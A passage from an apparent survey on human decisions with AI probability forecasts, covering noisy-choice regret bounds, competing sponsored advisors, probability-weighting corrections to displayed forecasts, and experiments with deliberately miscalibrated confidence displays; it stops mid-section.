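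Suppose the person with $t = 0.5$ responds with precision $\lambda = 10$. They act with probability 0.475 at a forecast of 0.49 and 0.525 at 0.51. They are still wrong slightly more often than right, and their swap regret is 0.025, compared with 0.23 at $\lambda = 100$. In general, the probability of acting changes by at most $\lambda/4$ times the change in the forecast, so nearby forecasts lead to similar behaviour and the forecasts' errors can cancel.

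Smooth calibration makes use of this. It weights the gaps between forecast and outcome by a function that changes only gradually with the forecast, and requires the weighted average to be small for every such function. In the example, the ordinary calibration error is 0.51 per round, but the smooth calibration error is about 0.005, because a gradually changing function gives forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 almost the same weight. Roth and Shi say the main advantage of this weaker requirement is that an advisor can meet it without randomizing, which is impossible for full calibration against an adversary. They credit this line of work to Kakade and Foster (2008) and Foster and Hart (2018), and note that the algorithms for smooth calibration are no faster than those for full calibration.

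For the act-or-not decision, the bound for a noisy person follows directly. Let $s$ be the smooth calibration error per round, with weights between −1 and 1 that change no faster than the forecast. If $\lambda$ is at least 4, then

$$\text{swap regret per round} \le R + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,s \le \frac{0.28}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,s.$$

A person could therefore have a reason to add noise on purpose. With $s = 0.005$, the right-hand side is smallest at a precision of about 10, where swap regret is at most about 0.053, whereas smooth calibration gives a best responder no useful guarantee. But the noise is worthwhile only as protection against forecasts like those in the example. If the forecasts are fully calibrated, adding noise can only lower the person's expected payoff.

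### Covering every noisy person at once

An advisor who serves many people doesn't know their utilities, and when those people choose noisily, the groups used in decision calibration need to change. Each round counts towards every action in proportion to the probability that the person takes it, rather than wholly towards one action. Unbiasedness under these weights is a smooth version of decision calibration. If forecasts satisfy it, forecasts and outcomes can again be exchanged in the swap regret proof, and only the response loss remains.

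With a binary event, the interval method of Roth and Shi already achieves it, even if the advisor doesn't know $\lambda$. Under quantal response, the forecasts at which an action's probability exceeds any given level form an interval, because the logarithm of $q_a$ is a straight line minus a convex function and so has a single peak. The weighted bias is an average of the biases over these intervals, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Swap regret per round is then at most $R + 2L|A|\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the largest bias on any interval, averaged over all rounds.

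For forecasts with two components, the intervals become convex polygons on a grid. There are many more polygons than intervals, and the rate for best responders worsens from $\sqrt{T}$ to $T^{5/8}$. Beyond two components, Roth and Shi list utility functions instead of regions. They round every utility function to one on a finite list and keep the forecasts unbiased for everyone whose utility function is on the list. The 0.49 and 0.51 example shows why this fails for best responders, since a person whose utility function is very close to one on the list can still have large swap regret.

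When people choose by quantal response, a guarantee for a person on the list carries over to anyone with similar utilities, with a small extra error. If two people's utilities differ by at most $\delta$, their probabilities of taking any action differ by at most $e^{2\lambda\delta}-1$. The algorithm must also sort the rounds by how likely each action was, using probability bins of width $\tau$. Rounding within a bin adds an error of order $\tau$, and controlling the bias in all bins adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{\tau T}$. These errors are of the same order when $\tau = T^{-1/3}$, which gives a total swap regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

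| Forecast components | Person's response | Total swap regret, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact best response | $T^{1/2}$ |
| 2 | Exact best response | $T^{5/8}$ |
| More than 2 | Quantal response, with precision growing like $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Any number | Exact best response to a rounded utility function | $T^{1/2}$ |

The condition on precision in the third row is a serious restriction. The proof includes a response loss of up to $(\ln|A|+1)/\lambda$ per round, and Roth and Shi make this shrink to zero as $T$ grows by setting $\lambda = (\ln k + 1)\sqrt{T}$, where $k$ is the maximum number of actions. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is a precision of 169. A person with that precision picks the worse action only 3% of the time, even when the payoffs differ by just 0.02. A person whose precision stays at 10 can lose up to 0.028 per round, or 278 in total, and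 this loss grows in proportion to $T$ whatever the algorithm does. The theorem therefore covers people who almost best-respond, but it doesn't guarantee that the per-round loss from ordinary human noise disappears over time.

The newer algorithm of Rivkin and colleagues also achieves a good rate without smoothness. Other work still assumes the rounding in the last row, which Roth and Shi call "perhaps less realistic". For example, the swap regret theorem of Lu and colleagues for non-linear losses assumes that people best-respond to a rounded approximation of their own loss function. An interface could do that calculation for them, but a person deciding alone has no reason to round in the required way.

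### Several advisors with their own interests

Collina and colleagues use noisy choice for a different purpose, to protect a person whose goals differ slightly from those of every advisor. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Each system's utility is higher for better treatments, but also for its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out, and the average of the systems' utilities matches the doctor's.

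The general assumption, market alignment, is that some weighted average of the advisors' utilities, plus a constant, is within $\varepsilon$ of the person's utility for every action and outcome. Each advisor commits to a rule for conducting conversations, much as a company deploys a fixed model. The person then talks to all of them, honestly reporting in each round the utility they expect from each action, and chooses by quantal response. The advisors know the person will behave this way when they pick their rules. The theorem covers any Nash equilibrium among the advisors, in which none can gain by changing its rule alone.

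The proof is based on what would happen if one advisor switched to helping the person as well as it could. In equilibrium, no advisor gains by doing so. If the person would end up with the same distribution of actions and outcomes whichever advisor switched, then the weighted average of the advisors' utilities would not rise either. This average is within $\varepsilon$ of the person's own utility, so the person's utility in equilibrium is at most $2\varepsilon$ lower than it would be after the switch.

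The noise is needed for the step that assumes the same result whichever advisor switches. After two different switches, the person's estimates of the utilities may differ slightly. If two drugs are nearly equally good for the patient, a best-responding doctor could prescribe one after the first switch and the other after the second. The patient would hardly be affected, but the drug companies would care a great deal, and the argument about their incentives would fail. Under quantal response, the prescription probabilities barely change. If a helpful advisor would teach the person the utility of every action to within $\varepsilon_u$, the person's shortfall from the best payoff achievable with everyone's information is at most

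$$2\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_u + \big(e^{4\lambda\varepsilon_u} - 1\big) + \frac{\ln |A|}{\lambda}.$$

Greater precision reduces the last term but increases the one before it. With two actions, utilities scaled from 0 to 1, perfect market alignment and $\varepsilon_u = 0.01$, the bound is 0.37 at a precision of 4. At a precision of 20 it exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the shortfall to 0.034 requires a precision of about 40 and estimates accurate to 0.0001.

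Collina and colleagues show that such estimates are achievable by using a theorem about how quickly honest conversation leads to agreement. They assume that the person and the advisors share a correct prior, update their beliefs perfectly, and hold information that is substitutes, meaning that knowing one party's information makes the other's less valuable. In the two-action example with a precision of 4, their full bound on the shortfall is 0.49 after $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ rounds of conversation. Real conversations may converge far faster than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee near-optimal payoffs for conversations of a realistic length.

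Most of the experiments test market alignment. In one, a language model scored 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt representing the person and under 100 variations of that prompt representing the advisors. The best weighted average of the advisors had about 52% less squared error than the best single advisor. In another, which used average human film ratings as the person's utility, the reduction was about 71%, although a simple average did worse than the best single advisor. These results support the idea that a mixture can match a person better than any one model. But the theorem requires a close match for every action and outcome, which a low average error does not ensure.

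Another version of the result needs neither noise nor assumptions about information. A person who first evaluates all the advisors and then consults only the one that offers the highest expected utility comes within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned advisor would provide. But this version requires the person to evaluate the advisors accurately and best-respond. Collina and colleagues also simulated a simplified form of this game, and in the equilibria they computed, the person always did at least as well as the theory predicts.

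### Which human errors the model leaves out

Quantal response makes two predictions that are easy to check. Errors become more common as the stakes shrink, and at equal distances from the threshold, the person wrongly acts as often as they wrongly hold back. In the ten-round example with $\lambda = 10$, dividing all payoffs by ten raises the error rate from 12% to 45%, while multiplying them by ten nearly eliminates errors.

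The person with $t = 0.9$ who waits for a forecast of 0.97 doesn't fit either prediction. They never act on a forecast of 0.95, whereas a quantal responder of any precision would act on it more than half the time, and higher stakes don't change their threshold. Their loss also comes from a different source. With uniform forecasts, a quantal responder with a precision of 20 loses 0.0032 per round, about 65% of it from acting on forecasts below 0.9, which the person who waits for 0.97 never does.

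The model therefore leaves out any error with a consistent direction. Such errors include treating high probabilities as lower than stated, misreading the advisor's confidence, and following or ignoring its advice too often. A biased person may also choose noisily, but the bias would be counted as extra randomness if only $\lambda$ were fitted.

Like the bounds for people who deviate, the model assumes that choices depend only on the forecast and chance, so a doctor who reacts to something they noticed in the patient can look merely noisy in the log. The model's predictions also depend on how the options are listed. At a forecast of 0.6 with $t = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 10$, it predicts that the person acts 88% of the time. If an interface splits "do not act" into two equivalent buttons, the predicted rate falls to 79%, even though the payoffs are unchanged.

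The theorems do not establish how large $\lambda$ is for people using AI forecasts, which is an empirical question. Roth and Shi justify the model by its long use in economics, and Collina and colleagues refer to "reasonable values" of the parameter, but neither paper estimates it from human decisions. An auditor could estimate it from a record of actions. If a person makes 12 errors in 100 rounds, and every round is at a distance of 0.2 from the threshold, the estimate is $\ln(88/12)/0.2$, or about 10, with a standard error of about 1.5. The auditor should also check on which side of the threshold the errors fall, because with equal numbers of rounds on each side, a quantal responder would make all 12 errors on the same side in only about one in 4,300 such records.

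To keep the two-action response loss below 0.01 at every forecast, the person needs a precision of at least 28. At a precision of 28, they would still choose the worse action 20% of the time when the difference is 0.05, but only 0.4% of the time when it is 0.2.

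## Probability weighting and corrected displays

Probability weighting is the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger and large ones as smaller than stated. It can explain why someone who should act at 0.9 would consistently wait for 0.97, which quantal response cannot. An interface designer who knew how a person weights probabilities could cancel the effect by displaying a different number from the forecast. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested such a display and found that people's decisions followed the predictions more closely. It is less clear whether people also decided better, and the corrected number misleads anyone who reads it literally.

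### The weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts, and worked out which sure amount each student considered as good as each gamble. The median student valued a 5% chance of \$100 at \$14 and a 95% chance at \$78. Tversky and Kahneman describe such choices with a decision weight, which takes the place of the probability when a person values a gamble:

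$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

If $\gamma = 1$, the weight equals the probability. Smaller values flatten the curve in the middle and steepen it near 0 and 1. The students' median $\gamma$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Nizri and colleagues use 0.71, which Rieger, Wang and Hens fitted to US respondents in a survey of 53 countries (*Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey*, 2017). At 0.71, a person treats a stated 5% as about 11% and a stated 90% as about 79%. The weight equals the probability at about 39%.

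Because $w$ is increasing, a person who treats the weight as the probability still follows a threshold rule in the act-or-not decision, but with the wrong threshold. The bounds for people with a shifted threshold therefore apply. If $t = 0.9$, the person acts only when the forecast reaches about 0.97, where $w(p) = 0.9$. If $t = 0.1$, they act once it reaches about 0.045. Weighting causes losses only if forecasts fall between the correct threshold and the person's own. In the ten-round example, with $t = 0.4$, the forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 get weights of 0.25 and 0.53, which are on the same sides of 0.4 as the forecasts, so the person makes no mistakes.

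The figure of 0.97 is uncertain because it is an extrapolation: Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. It is also sensitive to $\gamma$. With their median of 0.61, the person would wait for nearly 0.99.

### Is a decision weight a perceived probability?

The calculation also assumes that the person acts when $w(p) \ge t$, as if the weight were the probability they perceive. Prospect theory implies this rule if the person values money linearly and sees the decision as a choice between keeping $t$ for certain and taking a chance $p$ of receiving 1. If they instead see it as a gamble that gains $1-t$ or loses $t$, each outcome gets its own weight, and the two weights need not add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.71$ for both gains and losses, the person would then act from about 0.957. If losses also count 2.25 times as much as gains (Tversky and Kahneman's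 median estimate), the person would act only from about 0.986. A designer who knows the curve must therefore also know how the person frames the decision.

Tversky and Kahneman observed people's choices, which do not by themselves show why people weight probabilities. Some people may dislike giving up a sure gain for a likely one. In that case the response loss, which uses expected utility, counts this preference as a mistake, and a corrected display would push them into choices they would reject on reflection. If people instead misperceive the number or struggle with the calculation, the correction could help them.

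*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) gives evidence that probability weighting comes from the difficulty of the calculation. Enke and Graeber measured how unsure people were about which decision was best for them. Unsure people responded much less to the stated probabilities, both when the uncertainty arose naturally and when the researchers made the problem complex. Their summary for general readers gives the example of Barack Obama, who heard in 2011 that the probability of Osama bin Laden being in a certain compound was between 30% and 95%, and called it "50:50". If this uncertainty causes the weighting, $\gamma$ depends partly on the task, and a correction tuned on a confusing interface would be too strong on a clear one.

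Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, went further by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes containing \$25 and 10 containing nothing. A lottery paid the contents of one random box, while a "mirror" paid the average of all the boxes. The mirror in this example is worth \$22.50 for certain, so any other valuation is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Participants still overvalued mirrors with few winning boxes and undervalued those with many, about as strongly as they did the lotteries. Those who showed the pattern more strongly in one version also tended to in the other. Oprea concludes that much of what economists call probability weighting is error caused by complexity.

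Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attribute the similarity to a confusing design. They report that 75% of participants made errors on the comprehension questions and that these participants drove the result. These participants also often chose options that were worse in every respect, at 5 to 10 times the rate in earlier studies. Oprea replies that their main claim, that the pattern is absent for mirrors, depends on a choice they made in the analysis. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea adds that the original article did not reject prospect theory, because researchers had never agreed on what the theory describes. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that complexity matters but sees it as one cause of probability weighting, and so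 reads Oprea's results as support for the theory.

Whether an interface should try to remove probability weighting depends on what causes it. The case for correction is strongest when the person clearly wants to maximize expected payoff, as with a technician who replaces thousands of similar parts, because there is then little reason to prefer sure gains.

### Testing a corrected display

The correction of Nizri and colleagues applies the inverse of the weighting function to the forecast. If people treat a stated 97% as 90%, the interface displays 97% when the forecast is 90%. The inverse has no simple formula, so they use an approximation:

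$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\big(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

| Forecast | Decision weight without correction | Display with exact inverse | Display with approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 46.1% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| 80% | 68.2% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| 90% | 78.8% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 86.1% | 99.0% | 100.7% |

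Nizri and colleagues report that applying the weighting function and then the approximation returns the original probability to within one percentage point on average, but the errors are larger at high probabilities. For forecasts of about 91% and above, the formula gives more than 100%, so an interface would have to cap the displayed value.

They trained neural networks to predict rain in Australia and whether loans would be repaid, then calibrated them with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from the network's scores to the observed frequencies. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Accuracy stayed at about 80% for both.

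The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each of them saw 20 cases under one of five conditions:

- the network's raw probability
- the calibrated probability
- the calibrated probability with the correction
- the raw probability with the correction
- probabilities like those in the corrected, calibrated condition, but with random outcomes

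In the rain experiment, 150 participants imagined planning an outdoor activity. They saw only the predicted probability of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the loan experiment, 175 participants played bank officers. They read details of the borrower and the loan and rated how likely they were to approve it, then saw the predicted probability of repayment and could revise their rating. After each case, participants in both experiments saw the actual outcome, had to recall the prediction and the outcome, and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

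Nizri and colleagues computed the correlation between each participant's ratings and the predictions, then averaged the correlations within each condition. Calibration alone barely changed the average, which was slightly higher than with raw probabilities for rain and slightly lower for loans. With both calibration and the correction, the average was higher than in every other condition in both experiments. These differences were all statistically significant except the one from corrected raw probabilities in the loan experiment. The sizes of the correlations appear only in the paper's charts.

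Correcting the raw probabilities raised the correlation significantly for rain but hardly at all for loans. Stated trust was lowest when the outcomes were random, but it did not differ significantly among the other four conditions. It also did not change significantly between the first and last case. Asking people whether they trust a model would therefore have missed the change in how they used it.

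### Correlation and payoff

The experiments show that the displayed number affects behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the correction works by cancelling probability weighting, because weighting barely lowers the correlation between participants' answers and the forecasts. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a participant's answers equal $w(p)$ exactly, that correlation is already about 0.994, so even a perfect correction could hardly raise it.

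Probability weighting can lower the correlation noticeably only when people also answer noisily, because it compresses their answers and so makes the noise larger relative to the differences between them. But stretching the display would raise the correlation for any noisy participant, including one who does not weight probabilities. Suppose forecasts of 20% and 80% are equally common, and such a participant answers with the displayed number plus a random error with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The correlation between forecast and answer is 0.71. With the exact correction, the display shows 13.5% or 90.9%, and the correlation rises to 0.79.

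Stretching is probably not the whole explanation. If the raw rain network was overconfident, as neural networks often are, correcting its output would have stretched the display even further than correcting calibrated probabilities did, yet the correlation was lower. The correlation was also significantly lower when outcomes were random, even though the displayed numbers were similar, so participants evidently reacted to the advisor's record. Stretching the probabilities by some other formula would have tested the weighting explanation more directly.

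The experiments' reported results do not include payoff or regret by condition. In the rain experiment, participants received a flat \$1 and had no stated cost of cancelling, so no best response exists. In the loan experiment, pay depended on the participant's rating and whether the borrower repaid. A rating of 5 earned \$0.10 if the borrower repaid and lost \$0.10 if not. A rating of 4 had half those stakes, and a rating of 3 earned nothing. Ratings of 1 and 2 reversed the payoffs of 5 and 4. The best response is therefore a 5 whenever repayment is more likely than not and a 1 otherwise, however close the probability is to one half.

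A participant who best-responds can have a lower correlation between ratings and forecasts than one who earns less. With calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the best responder earns \$1.00 on average over 20 loans, and their ratings have a correlation of 0.87 with the forecasts. Someone who gives a rating of 1 to forecasts below 20%, 2 to those from 20% to 40%, and so on has a correlation of 0.98 but earns only \$0.80. The correction could therefore raise the correlation without raising anyone's earnings.

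Participants earned less than they could have. A person who always gave a 5 or a 1, following the calibrated network's prediction, would have been right about 81% of the time and earned about \$1.22 over 20 loans. The mean bonus across all five conditions was \$0.31. If everyone in the four informative conditions had followed such a rule and those with random outcomes had earned nothing on average, the mean would have been about \$0.98. Much of the shortfall may come from participants cautiously choosing the middle ratings, which a corrected display would reduce only indirectly.

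The groups were also small, with 30 participants per condition for rain and 35 for loans. Nizri and colleagues used the same $\gamma$ for everyone, taken from a separate study of choices between gambles. They acknowledge this and plan to estimate $\gamma$ for each domain. Harrison and Swarthout (2016) point out in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that borrowing parameters in this way is common. Rieger, Wang and Hens found in their survey that probability weighting varies with gender, economic conditions and culture, so a single value will be wrong for many users even within one country.

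### A reader who takes the display at face value

Suppose $t = 0.9$ and the advisor is calibrated, with forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1. The table compares a person who weights probabilities with $\gamma = 0.71$ to a literal reader, who best-responds to the displayed number.

| Display | Weighting reader acts from a forecast of | Weighting reader earns | Literal reader acts from a forecast of | Literal reader earns |
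|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast itself | 0.97 | 0.00255 | 0.90 | 0.00500 |
| Exact inverse | 0.90 | 0.00500 | 0.79 | −0.00126 |
| Approximate inverse | 0.84 | 0.00315 | 0.75 | −0.00612 |

Displaying forecasts through the exact inverse of the weighting function eliminates the weighting reader's response loss. But a forecast of 80% then appears as 90.9%, so the literal reader acts and loses 0.10 on average each time. Over all rounds, the literal reader would do better by ignoring the advisor and never acting. The literal reader is harder to protect than the weighting reader was, because they are already following the strategy recommended in the theorems about calibrated forecasts.

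If an interface must show everyone the same display, the exact correction raises the average payoff only if more than about 72% of readers weight probabilities in the assumed way. With the approximation, the share must exceed about 95%, because the approximation overshoots so far near the top of the scale that even readers who weight probabilities this way act too early and gain little. In Tversky and Kahneman's sample, 22 of 25 students showed the full pattern the theory predicts, preferring gambles for unlikely gains and likely losses and sure amounts otherwise. But the strength of the pattern varied, and the students chose between gambles rather than reading forecasts.

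These figures depend on the decision. If $t = 0.4$ and the advisor forecasts only 0.2 and 0.6, the exact inverse displays about 0.14 and 0.70, and both readers act correctly with or without the correction. If the person's threshold is available to the interface, it can check whether its forecasts often fall where the correction would change the person's action.

People who take the displayed probability literally may not keep doing so. When the exact correction displays 97%, the event fails to occur in about 10 of 100 rounds rather than 3. Someone who uses the system every day could notice this and start to discount the display, and the correction would then no longer fit them. Nizri and colleagues gave each participant only 20 cases in their experiments, too few for such learning to show up reliably.

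### Why the log needs both numbers

Correcting the display leaves the forecast calibrated but makes the displayed probability miscalibrated. When forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, correcting with the exact inverse of the weighting function gives the displayed probabilities an expected calibration error of about 0.06. This is about the same as the raw loan network's error, so an auditor who saw only the display could conclude that nobody had calibrated the advisor.

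The auditor would also misjudge the person if the log contained only one of the two numbers. A weighting reader with $t = 0.9$ who sees 90.9% is right to hold back, because the forecast was 80%, but this looks like a mistake if the log contains only the display. A literal reader who acts on the same display does so because it shows 90.9%, but seems to have acted at 80% for no reason if the log contains only the forecast. With both numbers and the action, the auditor can attribute the loss to the display.

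Recording the correction formula instead of the second number is not always enough. The exact inverse is strictly increasing, so an auditor could recover the forecast from the display if the log kept enough decimals. But if an interface uses the approximation and caps it at 100%, all forecasts from about 91% upwards are displayed as 100%. Then neither a person with $t = 0.95$ nor an auditor working from the displays can tell a forecast of 92% from one of 99%.

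### Frequencies in place of corrected numbers

An interface can also change the format of a forecast without changing its value. Instead of "90%", it can show "90 of 100 similar parts fail" or 100 dots with 90 filled in. The display remains calibrated, and a reader who takes it literally still best-responds to the forecast.

Oprea's lotteries tested the frequency format with real money. In the main experiment, 184 participants chose between sets of boxes and sure amounts that rose in steps of \$1. They received \$6 for taking part and had a 20% chance of also being paid according to one of their choices. Although the instructions described every lottery as a number of boxes out of 100, participants overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones. The same pattern appeared in a version with simpler arithmetic (90 participants) and in one that gave university participants more training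 and higher stakes (113 participants). Stating probabilities as frequencies therefore does not eliminate weighting. But no group saw the same lotteries as percentages, so the experiment cannot show whether frequencies reduce it.

The mirrors suggest why changing the format may not be enough. Some participants undervalued 90 boxes of \$25 even though every box would count towards their payment, so there was no chance to misjudge. On Oprea's account, they had trouble combining the numbers of boxes with the amounts inside. A dot plot could make 90 out of 100 easier to see without making that calculation easier. An interface with access to $t$ could do the calculation for the person by displaying the expected payoff of acting, $p - t$, next to the unaltered forecast. If Banki and colleagues are right that the pattern in lotteries reflects genuine preferences, even this should not change what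 a well-informed person chooses.

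## Misread confidence and deliberately miscalibrated displays

An interface can give people the wrong idea of an advisor's confidence without altering the forecasts. Many advisors show no number, so people must judge the advisor's confidence from the wording of an answer. A displayed number can also change people's confidence in their own judgment, and so whether they follow the advice. In two experiments, a miscalibrated display served people better than a calibrated one. In one, the display exaggerated the advisor's confidence, and people made more use of good advice. In the other, the display understated it, and people who had practised with that display later made better-calibrated judgments on their own.

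### Reading confidence from words

Large language models assign probabilities to possible answers but don't normally show them to users. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these probabilities with users' confidence in the models' answers. They showed 301 US participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for every question, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

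Some participants read the models' default explanations. Others read versions of three lengths that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's probability, to simulate an interface that fits the wording to that probability. In the table, discrimination is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

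| Measure and source of confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error: model's probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Expected calibration error: readers, default wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Expected calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model's probability | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: readers, default wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
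| Discrimination: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Poor calibration and poor discrimination affect decisions differently. If readers inflated every probability by the same rule, a corrected display could cancel the error, as with probability weighting. But a discrimination of 0.59 means that default explanations give readers much the same impression whether the answer is likely or unlikely to be right. No rule for acting on that impression can recover the missing information, so much of the forecasts' value is already lost when the person chooses an action.

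Longer explanations made this worse by raising readers' confidence without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of the model's confidence, a difference too small to be evidence of a real effect.

The improvement from matched wording is probably somewhat overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and discrimination 0.649, still better than with default wording. The questions were also harder than usual. GPT-4o answered 63% correctly, compared with 85% in the larger sample they came from, so a reader with accurate beliefs about ordinary trivia questions would have looked overconfident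 here.

Reading the model's confidence more accurately did not help participants choose better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who knows so little about the subject does best to accept the model's answer however confident it is, so knowing its confidence has no value. It would have value if the person could spend time or money looking up doubtful answers.

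### Exaggerating confidence so that people use good advice

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately miscalibrated the displayed confidence. They first recorded how people responded to unaltered advice in four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the US city in a photograph, sarcasm in an online comment, and a person's income level from census data. Each task had between 49 and 79 US participants, who answered 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice marked on the same slider, and could then change their response.

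The advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, not the output of a trained model. It was right about 80% of the time, as participants knew, and it was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074. Participants changed their response only about half the time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these records to train two small neural networks. One predicted whether a person would move the slider at all, and the other how far, based on the person's first answer, the advice and personal details such as age and education. They then looked for the display that would lead to the best final answers according to these networks. If the advisor gives its favoured answer odds of $o = p/(1-p)$, the display shows odds of

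$$o' = e^{\beta}\,o^{\alpha}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how quickly the displayed confidence rises with the advisor's confidence, and $\beta$ sets the minimum displayed confidence. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, for example, the display shows 60% as 80% and 90% as 96%, and it never shows less than 73% for the favoured answer. The favoured answer does not change. The fitted $\beta$ was large, so the display showed high confidence even when the advisor only slightly favoured one answer.

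An example adapted from their analysis shows how exaggeration can help. Suppose a person is 60% sure of an answer but is right on only 40% of such occasions, and a calibrated advisor gives the other answer a probability of 60%. The person switches only when the advisor's confidence exceeds their own by more than 10 points. If the display shows 60%, they keep their answer and are right 40% of the time. If it shows 71%, they switch and are right 60% of the time, although they now believe their chance of being right is 71%.

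Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the fitted display on 50 new US participants per task, half of whom saw the unaltered advice. In nearly all the tasks, advice improved accuracy more with the exaggerated display. They then recruited 50 UK participants for each of two tasks. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with the exaggerated display for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. Across both countries, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

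The display may have helped mainly by pushing people towards the advice. In a further test with 100 participants on the painting task, two displays showed the same confidence for every question, so they gave no information about when the advisor was unsure. Adjusted for participants' first answers, accuracy rose by 19.0 points with the unaltered advice, 28.5 with the fitted display, 26.5 with a constant moderate confidence and 29.1 with a constant high confidence. Each group had only 23 to 28 people, but there is no sign that varying the confidence in the fitted display improved accuracy.

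Pushing participants towards the advice was bound to help on average in these tasks, because the advisor was more accurate than unaided participants in all of them. For instance, it was right 90% of the time on paintings, compared with 64% for participants, and 78% on sarcasm, compared with 73%. The same push could make an expert who is usually better than the advisor less accurate, and Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts. They acknowledge that their display can mislead users and say the method is not yet suitable for practical use.

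### How the advisor's confidence changes the user's

The response model of Vodrahalli and colleagues treats each person as unchanging. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own judgment moves towards the confidence an AI displays. Their 270 US participants predicted whether people in census records earned more than \$50,000. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

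In the middle stage, participants stated their confidence in each answer before they saw the AI's prediction for that question, so the AI could influence that confidence only through earlier questions. The gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's shrank by about 0.4 standard deviations. In the last stage, without the AI, the gap was still about 0.3 standard deviations smaller than at the start. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised the participant, worked as an equal partner or decided alone while the participant watched. Telling participants after each question whether they had been right weakened the effect, and in that group the gap in the last stage was no longer significantly smaller than at the start.

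Adopting an AI's confidence can harm users even when the AI is calibrated. Someone who is right 64% of the time and adopts the AI's 80% confidence overestimates their own accuracy by 16 percentage points. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Another 44 were underconfident and less confident than the AI, so they could benefit from moving partway. Among participants who used the AI as an advisor, those with worse calibration more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right and had lower final accuracy.

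Every participant saw the same AI, and no group answered all 120 questions without one, so the experiment cannot fully separate the AI's influence from changes that would have happened anyway. But Li and colleagues report that accuracy stayed constant and that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI did not simply make everyone more confident.

The regret bounds assume that a person's response depends only on the current forecast. If someone becomes more confident in their own judgment, so that a forecast of 70% persuades them in the first round but not in the hundredth, their action also depends on the forecasts they have seen before.

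### Understating confidence to teach calibration

Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, tested whether this influence could be useful. They asked 300 US novices to judge the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that are a sign of cancer when there are too many. After studying 40 examples, participants judged 100 cells and learned the true type after each one. They then practised on another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each judgment. Finally, they judged cells with neither feedback nor the AI. Their chance of winning a \$4 bonus depended on their Brier score in this last phase, which rewarded them for reporting the probabilities they believed.

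Everyone practised with the same neural network, which was right about 94% of the time, and everyone knew this figure. The three groups of 100 differed only in the display:

- the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because the researchers who built it had trained it on human probability judgments
- recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four fifths of the cells
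- the predicted category alone

Hegeman and colleagues split the Brier score, here an average over judgments, into parts:

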